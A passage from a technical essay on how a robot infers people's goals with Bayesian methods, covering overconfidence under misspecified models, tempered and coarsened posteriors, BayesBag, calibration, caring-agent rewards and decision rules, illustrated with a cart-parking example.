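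*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes the same error in systems that learn to imitate experts. In its example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so in recordings of the expert, opening box 1 is perfect evidence that the prize is in box 1. A system trained on these recordings doesn't know where the prize is and picks a box at random. If it then treats its own choice as evidence, as it would the expert's, it becomes certain that the prize is in whichever box it picked. With the do rule, the probability stays at 50% until the box is open. Ortega and colleagues say that an agent can learn from the effects of its actions but not from the actions themselves.

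The cart robot could make this mistake if it had learned from recordings of human porters who knew where everyone was going and never blocked the right door. It would leave the cart in front of B because B is nearest, then infer from the cart's position that B cannot be anyone's goal. This false inference doesn't cause the robot to block B, but it removes any reason to move the cart.

An agent that excludes its own actions from its evidence can still be misled, because those actions change what other people do. With the cart in front of B, a colleague who wants B may try to get there through A. The robot really does observe these steps toward A, and if its model ignores the cart, they will raise its confidence that the colleague wants A. Economists study such situations as equilibria in which an action produces the data that seem to justify it. Jin shows that any action a learning agent settles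 on must be a best response to a belief that fits the data from that action. There may be no such action, and then the agent can keep switching between actions forever.

### Overconfidence in economics and neuroscience

In practice nobody knows the true hypothesis, so researchers have to look for overconfidence indirectly. In *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020) resampled published data to see whether the conclusions held up.

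One case was a well-known comparison of nine economic models of a type that central banks use for forecasts and policy. The original analysis gave one model, M3, a probability of 99%. Oelrich and colleagues generated 1,000 new versions of the dataset by drawing blocks from the original time series. In 35% of these versions, one model received a probability above 99%, but which model it was varied among five of the nine. The economists who made the original comparison apparently did not trust the result either, since they continued with a model that had received 1%.

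The other case concerned how the brain processes speech. An analysis of data from 25 people had given a probability of 100% to the hypothesis that sound enters a network of three brain regions at one particular region. When Oelrich and colleagues resampled the participants, most samples strongly supported the same region, a substantial minority strongly supported another, and few gave a moderate answer. This shows that the near-certainty depended on which people happened to take part, though resampling cannot show which region is right.

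Oelrich and colleagues then calculated how much the log-odds vary between datasets when someone compares two linear regression models with equal priors:

variance = (σ*²/σ²) × ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²/σ² + ½ × (σ*²/σ²)² × ‖H₁ − H₂‖²

Here σ*² is the true amount of noise in the data, and σ² is the amount the models assume. ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖ is the distance between the two models' best predictions, and ‖H₁ − H₂‖ measures how much flexibility each model has that the other lacks. False certainty is therefore most likely when the models make very different predictions, have separate sets of adjustable parameters, or assume too little noise. The formula has no term for how wrong the models are, but very wrong models can differ more from each other.

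All three conditions have counterparts in goal inference. If the candidate goals are doors on opposite sides of a room, their predictions differ greatly. GRAIL, the recogniser that learns people's habits, trains a separate model for each goal, so the models share none of their flexibility. A high β assumes little noise in people's behaviour. Raising β from 0.69 to 3 multiplies each step's contribution to the log-odds by about four and the variance of that contribution by about 19. The formula applies only to regression, so we can use it to identify likely causes of false certainty in goal inference, but not to predict how much there will be.

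### How far this applies to people's goals

As in these statistical examples, goal recognisers compare a short list of distinct hypotheses. Oelrich and colleagues consider such lists riskier than a continuous range, in which every hypothesis has close neighbours. But a walk across a room differs from a series of coin tosses in ways that limit the risk.

A walk is short, and at the robot's original β, ten random steps rarely make it certain. Someone heading for C also corrects their course, usually stepping right after drifting left, so the surplus stays small. Recognisers that score whole paths are also limited because their log-odds depend on how much closer the person has come to one door than to the other. If doors A and B are each five sideways steps away, and each step doubles the odds, the odds cannot exceed 32 to 1 however long the person zigzags between them.

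In the cart example, false certainty also does no additional harm to a colleague who is heading for C. While the robot is undecided between A and B, it leaves the cart in front of C. If it becomes certain of A, it moves the cart to door B, which is nearer, and this happens to clear door C. Uncertainty would be more useful if the robot asked for help when undecided, because the colleague could then mention C. After 1,000 steps, such a robot would have stopped asking in 82% of runs.

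The statistical results apply more directly to an agent that watches the same person on many separate occasions. Suppose the robot is inferring which of two rooms a colleague uses, and the colleague uses both equally. The robot considers only "uses A" and "uses B", and under either one it expects the colleague to go to that room on two trips out of three. Each trip is a new observation, and nothing pulls the difference between the number of trips to A and to B back towards zero. Within 100 trips, the probability the robot assigns to "uses B" falls below 1% at some point in 48% of runs. The robot then leaves the cart in front of the door to B, which the colleague needs on half of all trips.

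The robot could limit its certainty by assuming that people's habits change. If it moved 5% of its belief to an even split before each trip, as the drone did with its belief about β, the probability of B could never fall below about 2.5%. It would then keep B clear for this colleague, but also for someone who had only ever used room A.

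## A regression that more data made worse, and tempered beliefs as the repair

The cart robot becomes falsely certain because the colleague's goal is missing from its list. Bayes' rule can also go wrong when the list contains a hypothesis that is good enough for the job. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2017) gives an example in which the posterior moved away from such a hypothesis as data accumulated.

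The task was to predict a number Y from up to 50 input variables. The analysis compared 51 models, the first using none of the variables and each later one adding another. In the simulated data, Y was 0.1 times the sum of the first four variables, plus noise, so the model with four variables contained the correct relationship. But every model wrongly assumed the same amount of noise at every point. The noise actually depended on a simulated coin toss for each point. On heads, all the variables and Y were exactly zero. On tails, the variables took random values and Y was noisy.

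Although the zero points fit the correct relationship perfectly, standard Bayes put most of its probability on models with more and more variables as data came in. It predicted badly and underestimated its own errors. When the researchers made the noise even, the same analysis did well on all of these measures.

Standard Bayes recovered only with far more data, and it took longer with 100 variables than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect, but have not proved, that it would never recover with an unlimited number of variables. They also admit to choosing data that would cause trouble. Milder versions of the data caused a milder form of the same problem, and the two cite a preliminary study that found the problem in Seattle airport temperatures and London air pollution.

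### Bad hypotheses that predict well together

This may not contradict Berk's theorem, under which the posterior ends up on the hypotheses closest to the truth. Such theorems need stronger conditions when every hypothesis is wrong, and those conditions may fail here.

The problem arises because models that predict badly on their own can predict well when combined. Each model's predictions have the same spread at every input. A weighted mixture of many complicated models can have a narrow spread at zero, where the models agree, and a wide spread elsewhere, where they disagree. The mixture therefore imitates the uneven noise, even though the models in it describe the relationship badly. After about 90 data points, the mixture had outpredicted the best single model by a margin that would have had a probability below one in ten trillion if the models and prior had been right. Grünwald and van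 Ommen call this hypercompression.

The cart robot's list has a similar weakness. An even mixture of A and B gives each kind of step a probability of 1/2, which is exactly right for a colleague heading to C, even though neither A nor B is the colleague's goal. Good predictions from the mixture are therefore no evidence that the true goal is on the list.

### Making each step count for less

The proposed repair is to raise the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate. The result is a tempered posterior:

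P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | goal)^η

At η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and at η = 0 the agent learns nothing. For values in between, each observation changes the log-odds by η times as much as it would under Bayes' rule.

If the colleague takes ten steps toward A, the likelihood ratio is 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, and standard Bayes gives B a probability of 1/1,025. With η = 0.1, the ten steps count as one, so the ratio is 1,024^0.1 = 2 and B has a probability of 1/3. The robot would now block B after 67 steps in a row toward A, rather than after seven.

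Grünwald and van Ommen choose η with a method called SafeBayes, which tries values from 1 down to 1/256. For each value, it goes through the data in order and computes the tempered posterior from the points so far. It then calculates the average penalty for predicting the next point with a single hypothesis drawn at random from that posterior. The penalty is minus the logarithm of that point's probability under the hypothesis. SafeBayes picks the η with the lowest total penalty.

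SafeBayes scores single hypotheses because scoring their mixture would reward hypercompression and favour values of η near 1. Grünwald and van Ommen tried learning η in the ordinary Bayesian way, and it failed badly.

In the regression with uneven noise, SafeBayes consistently chose values below 1 and soon found the right number of variables. It needed about twice as much data as it did with even noise, which is reasonable when half the points carry almost no information. With even noise, it did slightly worse than standard Bayes.

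### How small η has to be

Grünwald and van Ommen also explain when tempering works. The best hypothesis is the listed one closest to the truth. Every other hypothesis has a likelihood ratio against the best one. If this ratio, raised to the power η and averaged over the true distribution of the data, is at most 1 for every other hypothesis, standard theorems apply again and the tempered posterior settles on the best hypothesis.

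Take the colleague who wants C when C is slightly nearer to A, so that 55% of steps look "toward A". A is then the best listed goal, and the condition for B is

0.55 × 2^(−η) + 0.45 × 2^η ≤ 1

which holds for η up to 0.29. Without tempering, the robot is more than 99% confident in B at some point in 25% of runs, if it watches for long enough. With η = 0.29, this happens in only 1% of runs. But the robot still ends up certain of A, and the colleague still wants C.

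If the steps are evenly split, the average is above 1 for every positive η, so no fixed η is small enough. The log-odds still follow a random walk, but with smaller steps, so at η = 0.1 the robot takes about 100 times as long to become falsely certain.

SafeBayes would not help the robot here. When A and B predict the steps equally badly, every η has the same expected penalty, so the choice of η is down to chance. When A predicts slightly better, SafeBayes on average favours η = 1, because that moves probability to A fastest. SafeBayes selects η for good predictions, but what matters for the robot is whether the probability of B is above or below 1%.

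### What tempering leaves unchanged

If all goals start out equally likely, tempering cannot change their order. It raises every likelihood to the same positive power, which brings them closer together without changing which is largest. A robot that always acts on its top-ranked goal would therefore behave as before.

Tempering can change which goal ranks first if the priors differ. Suppose goal A starts at 20% and goal B at 80%, and the colleague takes three steps toward A. Standard Bayes raises A to 67%. With η = 0.5, A reaches only 41%, so B stays ahead.

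Door C's probability stays at zero because its prior is zero and tempering does not change the prior. Tempering can even make things worse for a colleague who wants C, because the robot leaves the cart at C while it is unsure between A and B, and a low η keeps it unsure for longer.

Tempering also cannot help someone who has made their own goal unreachable, because a cost-based recogniser gives that goal a likelihood of exactly zero.

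### Why this differs from lowering β

Tempering and lowering β both make the robot less certain, and they are easy to confuse. Write Q(a, g) for the value of action a under goal g. The Boltzmann model divides by a normalising term that makes the probabilities of all the available actions add up to one:

P(a | g) = e^(βQ(a, g)) / Z(β, g), where Z(β, g) = Σ e^(βQ(a′, g))

and the sum runs over all available actions a′. Now compare the two changes:

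- tempering: P(a | g)^η = e^(ηβQ(a, g)) / Z(β, g)^η
- replacing β by ηβ: e^(ηβQ(a, g)) / Z(ηβ, g)

The numerators are the same. Tempering raises the old normalising term to the power η, while lowering β computes a new one. The contribution of the normalising terms to the log-odds of A against B is

- tempering: −η × ln(Z(β, A) / Z(β, B))
- lowering β: −ln(Z(ηβ, A) / Z(ηβ, B))

Adding a constant to all the values for one goal doesn't affect either method, so we can set the best action's value to 0 under each goal. If Z is then the same for both goals at every β, both contributions are zero and the methods agree; otherwise they agree only by coincidence.

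In the cart example, each goal has one good step and one step that is worse by the same amount, so Z is the same for both goals, and setting η = 0.1 is equivalent to lowering β from 0.69 to 0.069. Now suppose the goals start out equally likely and the colleague can step in four directions. All four are equally good for A. For B, one step is best, the step the colleague takes is 1 unit worse, and the other two are each 5 units worse than the best.

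| Settings | Probability of A after the step |
|---|---|
| β = 3, η = 1 | 84% |
| β = 3, η = 0.1 | 54% |
| β = 0.3, η = 1 | 42% |

At β = 3, the model assigns a high probability to someone who wants B taking the best step almost every time, so a slightly worse step is evidence for A. At β = 0.3, small mistakes are likely and large ones less so. The colleague avoided the two worst steps, and under this setting that is evidence for B. Lowering β has reversed the ranking of the goals, which tempering could not do.

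Lowering β also changes what the robot expects people to do next, because it assumes they act more randomly. Tempering keeps the same model of people but reduces how much the robot learns from each action. The drone that met a pedestrian walking round a spill needed a lower β, because its model listed only one goal. Tempering would have left that goal's probability at 100% and the drone's predictions as narrow as before.

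Grünwald and van Ommen note a similar difference in regression, where η and the assumed precision of the measurements are interchangeable inside the exponential but not in the normalising factor in front of it.

### Limiting the total evidence

A fixed η only delays false certainty, so one alternative is to lower η as the evidence grows. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, start from the idea that the observed data are a slightly corrupted version of data that would fit the model. Instead of treating the observations as exact, they condition on the ideal data being close to them. If the designer has only a rough idea how close, the result is approximately a tempered posterior with

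η = m / (m + n)

where n is the number of observations and m is a constant that the designer sets. The n observations together count as mn / (m + n), which never exceeds m.

They illustrate this with a test of whether a coin is fair. They allow for corruption that shifts the share of heads by about two percentage points, which gives m = 1,250. If the coin lands heads 51% of the time, standard Bayes eventually rejects fairness, but the coarsened posterior still favours it. If the coin lands heads 56% of the time, both reject fairness.

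The next table gives the chance that the cart robot is more than 99% confident in A or B when the colleague wants C and the steps are evenly split.

| Steps | Standard Bayes | η = 0.1 | Coarsened, m = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 48% | under 0.1% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 3% | 2% |
| 10,000 | 94% | 50% | under 0.1% |

Only the coarsened posterior becomes safer in the long run, because the surplus of steps in one direction grows with √n while the weight on each step shrinks almost in proportion to 1/n.

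The designer still has to choose m, which is awkward in the cart example. In Miller and Dunson's scheme, 1/m is the expected size of the mismatch, measured as a divergence. For a colleague who wants C, that divergence was 0.059, so m should be about 17. But if the colleague wants A and walks just as the model predicts, the probability of B settles at 1.9%, and the robot would keep protecting B however long it watched. Miller and Dunson say the main disadvantage of their approach is that it can leave too much uncertainty when the model is better than expected.

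### Letting the data choose η

Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, compared several ways of choosing η in simulated regressions with 100, 1,000 and 5,000 observations. The model was correct in one version and lacked an important variable in the other.

| Method | Correct model | Missing variable |
|---|---|---|
| SafeBayes | Roughly constant | Roughly constant |
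| Cross-validation on squared error | Roughly constant | Roughly constant |
| Bayesian cross-validation | Effectively infinite about half the time, otherwise shrinking | Shrinks roughly as 1/n |
| Fitting on 70% of the data, testing on 30% | Effectively infinite about half the time, otherwise shrinking | Effectively infinite about half the time, otherwise shrinking |

An infinite η puts all the probability on whatever fits the data best, so the cart robot would be certain of A after a single surplus step. In a test on the wages of 28,155 American men, Bayesian cross-validation chose an effectively infinite η every time, while SafeBayes chose values close to 1.

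Ray and colleagues prove that the tempered posterior still narrows around the best-fitting parameters, in the usual bell shape, if η shrinks more slowly than 1/n. If η shrinks as fast as 1/n, the total weight of the evidence stays bounded, as in coarsening, and this guarantee fails in general. Statisticians usually want a posterior that narrows, but when a robot's best-fitting goal is wrong, narrowing is the problem because it makes the robot more confident in that goal.

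McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) explain why choosing η by its predictions can be so erratic. They prove that, once a dataset is moderately large and the posterior has concentrated, all values of η in a fixed range give almost the same predictions, whether or not the model is correct. Comparing predictions therefore gives little basis for choosing among those values. In small samples η can matter, which is consistent with the regression results of Grünwald and van Ommen. The theorem does not cover coarsened posteriors, because they never fully concentrate.

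The same difficulty arises in the cart example well before the robot has much data. If the robot gives B a probability of 3%, it predicts a 65.7% chance that the next step will be toward A. If it gives B 0.5%, it predicts 66.5%. A few walks would not be enough to tell these predictions apart, yet the robot blocks B only when it gives B 0.5%.

Other methods set η without evaluating predictions. Holmes and Walker (2017), in *Assigning a value to a power likelihood in a general Bayesian model*, choose η so that the expected information gain from one real observation is the same as it would be if the model were true. In one example, their model implied that the variance of the counts would equal their mean of 3.33, but the actual variance was 14.44, and the method gave an η below 1. If the data vary less than the model predicts, η can be above 1.

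*Calibrating generalized predictive distributions* (2021) proposes another method, which tries to choose η so that ranges meant to contain the right parameter 95% of the time do so in about 95% of resampled datasets. This method tended to give the most reliable ranges in Wu and Martin's *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020), but in some of their examples the model was too wrong for any method to succeed. Onizuka's *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026) derives a direct formula that tends to make such ranges less overconfident. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that one simple check proposed recently, which compares the data with data simulated from the tempered posterior, cannot distinguish between values of η in the standard linear model with normal noise.

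Jewson (2026) points out in a review, *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, that a single η cannot in general correct the uncertainty about every parameter. The colleague who makes a fresh decision on only 10% of steps shows a related limit. After seven steps toward A in a row, the robot would get the right answer with η = 0.19, but after 100 it would need η = 0.06. If the colleague then turned toward B, that step should get its full weight, because only a fresh decision could have caused it. Tempering discounts the turn as heavily as the steps that continued in the same direction, so a model of how people stick to their decisions would be better than any η.

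Tempering also does not reveal that the model is wrong. Thomas and Corander (2019), in *Diagnosing model misspecification and performing generalized Bayes' updates via probabilistic classifiers*, check for this by training a classifier to tell real data from data simulated by the model. If it succeeds, the model is missing something. In one test, the real data had more extreme values than any version of the model could produce, and the classifier detected the mismatch even at the best η (p = 0.000003). The robot's designers could use the same test to compare recorded walks with simulated walks to A and B, and discover that some people were going elsewhere.

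### Averaging over resampled steps

Huggins and Miller leave the likelihood unchanged and test how much the answer depends on the particular data. Their method, BayesBag, makes about 100 new datasets by drawing observations at random, with replacement, from the original. It then computes the ordinary posterior for each one and averages the results.

In the earlier walk, 54 of 100 steps were toward A, and standard Bayes gave A a probability of 99.6%. Averaged over resampled walks, the probability of A is only 78%, because in many of them more steps go toward B than toward A. The average is 66% when each resampled walk has 32 steps, and the robot leaves B free in both cases.

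When two hypotheses are equally wrong and the dataset is very large, standard Bayes puts nearly all the probability on one of them. Huggins and Miller prove that the probability BayesBag assigns to either hypothesis is instead equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%. If the resampled datasets are much smaller than the original, though still large, that probability settles at 50%. BayesBag also helps when one hypothesis is better. In a case where standard Bayes strongly favours the worse hypothesis in about one in 50 datasets, BayesBag gives that hypothesis a probability above 90% in only about seven in 100,000.

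They also tried BayesBag on the DNA of 13 whale species and a hippopotamus, using five models of evolution. Several pairs of models had no plausible family trees in common under standard Bayes, but every pair overlapped under BayesBag, typically by 30% to 50% of the probability. This makes the results more consistent, though they could still be wrong.

BayesBag fails for the cart robot when the steps all point the same way. If the colleague takes ten steps toward A, every resampled walk also has ten steps toward A, and the average is still 1/1,025. So BayesBag doesn't reduce the robot's overconfidence when the colleague takes several steps for one reason, such as to walk round a table. Huggins and Miller's theory assumes independent observations, and they leave dependent data to future work. Resampling whole trips rather than steps would avoid this problem, but only if the robot had watched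 the same colleague many times. Like tempering, BayesBag leaves the probability of door C at zero.

### Checking the probabilities against past episodes

If the robot has records of past walks and where they ended, its designers can check its probabilities with a reliability curve. They group the walks by the probability the robot gave a goal, then plot how often that goal was the true one. If the robot is well calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. If the goals it rated at 99% were right only 88% of the time, the curve falls below the diagonal there.

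Calibration alone is a weak requirement. If half of all colleagues go to A and half go to B, a robot that always gives each goal 50% is perfectly calibrated but no help in predicting where a particular colleague will go. Forecasters therefore also use scores that reward informative probabilities. The Brier score is the sum, over all goals, of the squared difference between the goal's predicted probability and its outcome, which is 1 for the true goal and 0 for the others. The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true goal. Lower is better for both, and a robot minimises its expected score by reporting the correct probabilities.

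The log score is a better guide than the Brier score for a considerate agent because it penalises the harmful mistake more than the harmless one, while the Brier score does the reverse. On average, the harmless mistake of computing 50% for B instead of 40% adds 0.02 to the Brier score and 0.020 to the log score. The harmful mistake of computing 0.5% instead of 3% adds only 0.00125 to the Brier score but 0.029 to the log score. The log score is also infinite if a single colleague in the records went to door C, so the designers would at least learn that a goal was missing.

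Temperature scaling uses such records to correct overconfidence. It raises each goal's probability to the power 1/T, rescales the results to sum to one, and picks the T that gives the best log score on past episodes. When all goals start out equally likely, this is the same as tempering with η = 1/T. When the priors differ, temperature scaling flattens them too, while tempering leaves them unchanged. Suppose the robot gave B a probability of 0.8% after a colleague took seven steps toward A, but 12% of those colleagues went to B. Matching the 12% requires T of about 2.4, or η of about 0.4. This fits η to people's actual goals, which are what the designers care about, rather than to predictions of the next step.

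### Rare goals disappear in the average

A robot can be calibrated on average and still harm people with unusual goals. Suppose it gave B a probability of 0.5% for each of 1,000 past colleagues, and five of them went to B, so its calibration was perfect. Under the 1% rule it should block B, which saves 1,000 units of effort but makes those five colleagues lose a total of 500.

But suppose all five were among the 50 colleagues who use a wheelchair, because only door B has a ramp. For these 50, the probability of B was 10%, and blocking it saved 50 units, but they lost 500. A robot that blocked B for everyone except this group would have saved 950 units without a loss to anyone. The reliability curve cannot show this, because it puts all 1,000 colleagues in the same group.

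Small probabilities are also hard to check. As with the drone's collision limit, confirming a rate below 1% would take about 300 such episodes in which no colleague goes to B. Even if the true rate is 0.5%, the chance of seeing none in 300 episodes is only 22%. Summary figures don't help much. If these episodes make up one in 50 of the total, an error of 2.5 percentage points in them adds 0.0005 to the average calibration error, far less than the 0.04 that remained in Gaus and colleagues' kitchen system.

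The harm may also be missing from the records. If the robot blocked B in the past, people who wanted B may have left by another door, and the records will list that door as their goal. Recalibrating on these episodes would make the robot more confident that nobody needs B. To avoid this, the designers need some episodes in which the robot left every door free, or they need to ask people where they meant to go.

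### Is a tempered belief still coherent?

Many Bayesians will not accept tempering, because it departs from Bayes' rule. With η = 0.1, the robot gives B a probability of 1/3, although its own model and Bayes' rule imply 1/1,025. They would argue that the robot should use 1/1,025 if its model can be trusted, and that otherwise its designers should write a better model rather than change the rule for learning from it.

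Miller and Dunson agree that anyone who can easily model the cause of the mismatch should do so, but point out that this is often impractical. They also argue that a coarsened posterior comes from ordinary Bayesian inference with less information, since it conditions on the data being roughly right.

Holmes and Walker question whether Bayes' rule should have special status when every hypothesis is false, since the likelihood then only measures how badly each hypothesis fits. An update is coherent if the agent reaches the same belief whether it takes in the evidence all at once or in parts. Citing earlier work with Bissiri, they report that a coherent update based on such a measure must multiply the prior by the likelihood raised to some power. Bayes' rule sets that power to 1, but coherence doesn't require this value. The cart robot with η = 0.1 also updates coherently, since ten steps give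 B a probability of 1/3 whether it processes them together or five at a time.

Grünwald and van Ommen reply that, for a small enough η, the tempered posterior is identical to a standard posterior under a different model, in which the best hypothesis is exactly true. Nobody can write that model down, because it includes the unknown true process, but the unknown part cancels when computing the posterior. This reply does not apply to the colleague whose steps are evenly split between A and B, because no positive η is small enough in that case.

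These replies justify using some fixed η, but not any particular value, and they fit less well when η changes with the data. With m = 10, a coarsened posterior counts ten steps as five. If the robot processes five steps, stores the result as its new prior and then processes five more, it counts the same ten steps as 6.7. A robot that uses coarsening therefore has to keep all its observations and recompute its belief from the beginning after each step.

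## A shared key and the value of keeping options open

A designer can also change how the cart robot acts on its beliefs, without tempering the beliefs themselves. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, who proposed the caring coefficients, tried several ways of doing this in a small gridworld based on Minecraft. Agents collect wood and a hammer and take them to a factory to make a box. They need a key to enter the factory, and there is only one, so an agent that leaves with it stops everyone else from making a box.

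### Three ways to count other people

As before, the agent weights its own reward by α₁ and the value of its final state s for others by α₂. That value, F(s), has three versions:

- expected value: F(s) = Σ P(V) × V(s)
- worst case: F(s) = the lowest V(s) among all V with P(V) > 0
- losses only: F(s) = Σ P(V) × min(V(s), V(s₀))

Each V is a hypothesis about what someone will later want and be able to do, and V(s) is the reward they can expect if they start from s. The starting state is s₀, and P(V) is the agent's probability for the hypothesis. The worst-case version uses P(V) only to identify which hypotheses have zero probability. The losses-only version gives the agent no credit for leaving people better off than they were at the start.

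One experiment shows how the three versions differ. Six agents enter a room one at a time, each through its own door, to play with a doll. With the expected-value reward, the acting agent leaves the doll close to most of the other agents. With the worst-case reward, it puts the doll where the longest walk any of them must take to reach it is as short as possible. With the losses-only reward, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make the walk longer for one of the others. An agent with no added reward takes the doll away.

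The added reward comes only at the end, so an agent that expects others to do badly could avoid the penalty by never finishing. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that the expected-value version does not have this problem if every step gives the agent a negative reward, later rewards count in full, and the agent can always finish.

### The price of a key

When two agents work at the same time, the caring agent instead receives a share of the other's expected reward at every step. The other agent follows a fixed routine and, if the key is missing, waits at a storage place until the key is back. The table gives the rewards with α₁ = 1.

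| Weight on the other agent, α₂ | What the caring agent does | Caring agent | Other agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The caring agent loses 1 unit by returning the key and spares the other agent a loss of 90, so even a very small weight is enough to make it return the key. A weight above 1 only moves 8 units from one agent to the other. In a version where the other agent arrives later, large weights do harm, because the caring agent carries extra wood to the factory for its successor and loses more than the successor gains.

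The figure of 90 depends on the designers' choice of a 100-unit penalty for an agent that cannot make its box. With a penalty of 1,000, returning the key would save 990 and the threshold would be 1/990. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues say that agents' rewards may be on very different scales, and that weights to correct for this may be hard to find.

The caring agent in this experiment knew that the other agent needed the key. As an illustration, suppose that it only gives this a probability p, and that the key is otherwise useless to the other agent. Returning the key then has an expected benefit of 90 × p, so the caring agent returns it only if

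p × α₂ > 1/90

With α₂ = 1, the agent will not leave with the key if p is above 1.1%, a threshold close to the cart robot's. As with the cart, the agent chooses differently if it computes a probability of 0.5% when the correct one is 3%. It leaves with the key and saves 1 unit, while the other agent loses 2.7 units on average.

A designer who expects such errors could raise α₂ to 10. The threshold would fall to 0.11%, and the agent would still return the key if it understated the probability by a factor of ten. But the same weight applies to everything else the agent does, so whenever it is sure that someone needs the key, it would also stand aside and wait, or carry wood that isn't worth the effort.

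Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also tested a version that counts options directly by adding α₂ times the probability that the next agent can still start its task. Five agents may need the key to a mail room, each with a probability of 20%, and some cannot enter every room where the key can be stored. With α₂ = 1, the acting agent leaves the key in the nearest room, which two of the five can enter. With α₂ = 5, it walks further to a room that four can enter. With α₂ = 25, it goes to the common area, where all five can reach the key.

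At α₂ = 25, including the fifth agent is worth 25 × 20%, or 5 steps. If the acting agent had put the fifth agent's probability at 2% instead of 20%, including it would have been worth half a step, and the key would have gone to the room the fifth agent cannot enter.

The weights can also differ between people. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) suggests giving more weight to groups that would otherwise do worse. In the earlier example of 1,000 colleagues, the five who wanted door B were all wheelchair users. If the robot counts a wheelchair user's loss ten times, a 0.5% probability of B is enough to keep B free for everyone. The robot then spends 1,000 units of effort to prevent 500 units of loss, which is justified only if the designer really considers those losses more important.

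### Four rules for parking the cart

The 1% rule maximises expected value, but the robot could use its posterior in other ways. The next table shows the sum of the robot's extra effort and the colleague's loss, weighted equally.

| Cart in front of | Colleague wants A | Colleague wants B | Colleague wants C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 101 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 101 |

A robot that acts on the most likely goal treats that goal as certain. A robot that protects against the worst case considers every goal with a probability above zero, finds the largest loss each parking place could lead to, and picks the place where that loss is smallest.

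A robot can also minimise its largest possible regret. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) defines regret as the difference in value between a plan and the best plan for the true reward. If the colleague wants B, blocking B has a loss of 100 and the best plan has a loss of 1, so blocking B has a regret of 99.

The table below shows which door each rule chooses under four sets of beliefs. In the third row, the robot also gives a one-in-a-million chance to the strange possibility that the colleague wants the whole room clear for a delivery, in which case the colleague loses 100 wherever the cart stands.

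| Robot's beliefs | Likeliest goal | Expected value | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 97%, B 3% | B | C | C | C |
| A 99.5%, B 0.5% | B | B | C | C |
| A 97%, B 3%, tiny chance of a delivery | B | C | B | C |
| A 1.9%, B 98%, C 0.1% | A or C | C | B | B |

Acting on the most likely goal is the most dangerous rule in the first row, and it would block B even if B had a probability of 49%. The expected-value rule gets the first row right, but an understated probability changes its choice in the second. The worst-case rule would choose C in both rows, even if the robot gave B a probability of one in a billion. Tempering never turns a positive probability into zero or the reverse, so it makes no difference to this rule.

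The worst-case rule does not protect goals with a probability of exactly zero, so in the first two rows a colleague who wants C loses 100 units.

Adding C to the list creates a different problem. In the last row, every parking place now blocks a door that someone might want, and the worst-case rule picks the place in front of B because the highest cost there is 100 rather than 101. The colleague almost certainly wants B, so the expected cost is 98, compared with 1.1 for parking in front of C. More steps toward B would not help, because under the Boltzmann model the probability of A or C never reaches zero.

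In the third row, a far-fetched goal determines the robot's choice. Nothing the robot does would help with the delivery, so considering that goal makes the worst case about equally bad for every action. The robot then blocks B to save 1 unit of effort, ignoring the 3% chance that the colleague wants B.

Minimising regret avoids this mistake because it subtracts the loss that the robot cannot prevent. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020) recommends regret for a similar reason, since planning for the worst case often makes an agent too cautious. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) proves that if outcomes divide clearly into successes and failures, and some plan succeeds wherever success is possible, minimising the largest regret selects such a plan. It also shows that neither the worst-case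 rule nor the expected-value rule always does so. In one example, a plan that always succeeds earns 75, but five riskier plans average 80, so the expected-value rule chooses one of them.

In the last row, no parking place is safe for all three doors, so the theorem does not help, and the regret rule blocks B as well. As Gray points out in *Evaluating Choice Under Ignorance*, the rule can also change its choice because of an option it does not take. Suppose the robot could use the cart to wedge door B open. This would gain 10 units if the colleague wants B and lose 200 otherwise, because it sets off an alarm. Blocking B now has a regret of 110 instead of 99, so the rule switches from B to A or C, even though it never chooses to wedge the door open, which has a regret of 200.

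*Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (Harsanyi, 1975) argues that protecting against the worst case leads to absurd decisions, and Wolfgang Schwarz argues that there is no good way to decide without probabilities. The last row of the table supports them. Their argument shows that the robot needs probabilities, but it doesn't show that the robot should trust the ones it has. A designer could apply the worst-case rule only to goals with a probability above, say, 0.1%, so that the delivery no longer determines the choice. But the choice would then depend again on whether the robot's smallest probabilities are right.

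### Preserving abilities without guessing goals

Another group of methods does not infer goals from behaviour. Their designers wanted to prevent side effects, meaning damage to things the agent's task never mentioned. Developers still have to test for such damage. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) grades assistants partly on the state in which they leave every simulated business and mailbox.

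Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, reward an agent for remaining able to do whatever its designer might ask next. An agent that breaks a vase on its way across the room could not later put flowers in it. The agent's bonus at the end of its task is

β × Σ F(i) × γ^N(i)

Here β is the weight on future tasks and is unrelated to model confidence. F(i) is the probability of future task i, N(i) is the number of steps the agent would need to complete it, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. A task that has become impossible adds nothing. Before the end, the agent receives 1 − γ times this bonus at each step.

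The agent treats every possible state of the world as an equally likely future goal, so door C is always included and no sequence of steps can make the agent falsely certain. However, the agent also learns nothing from what people do.

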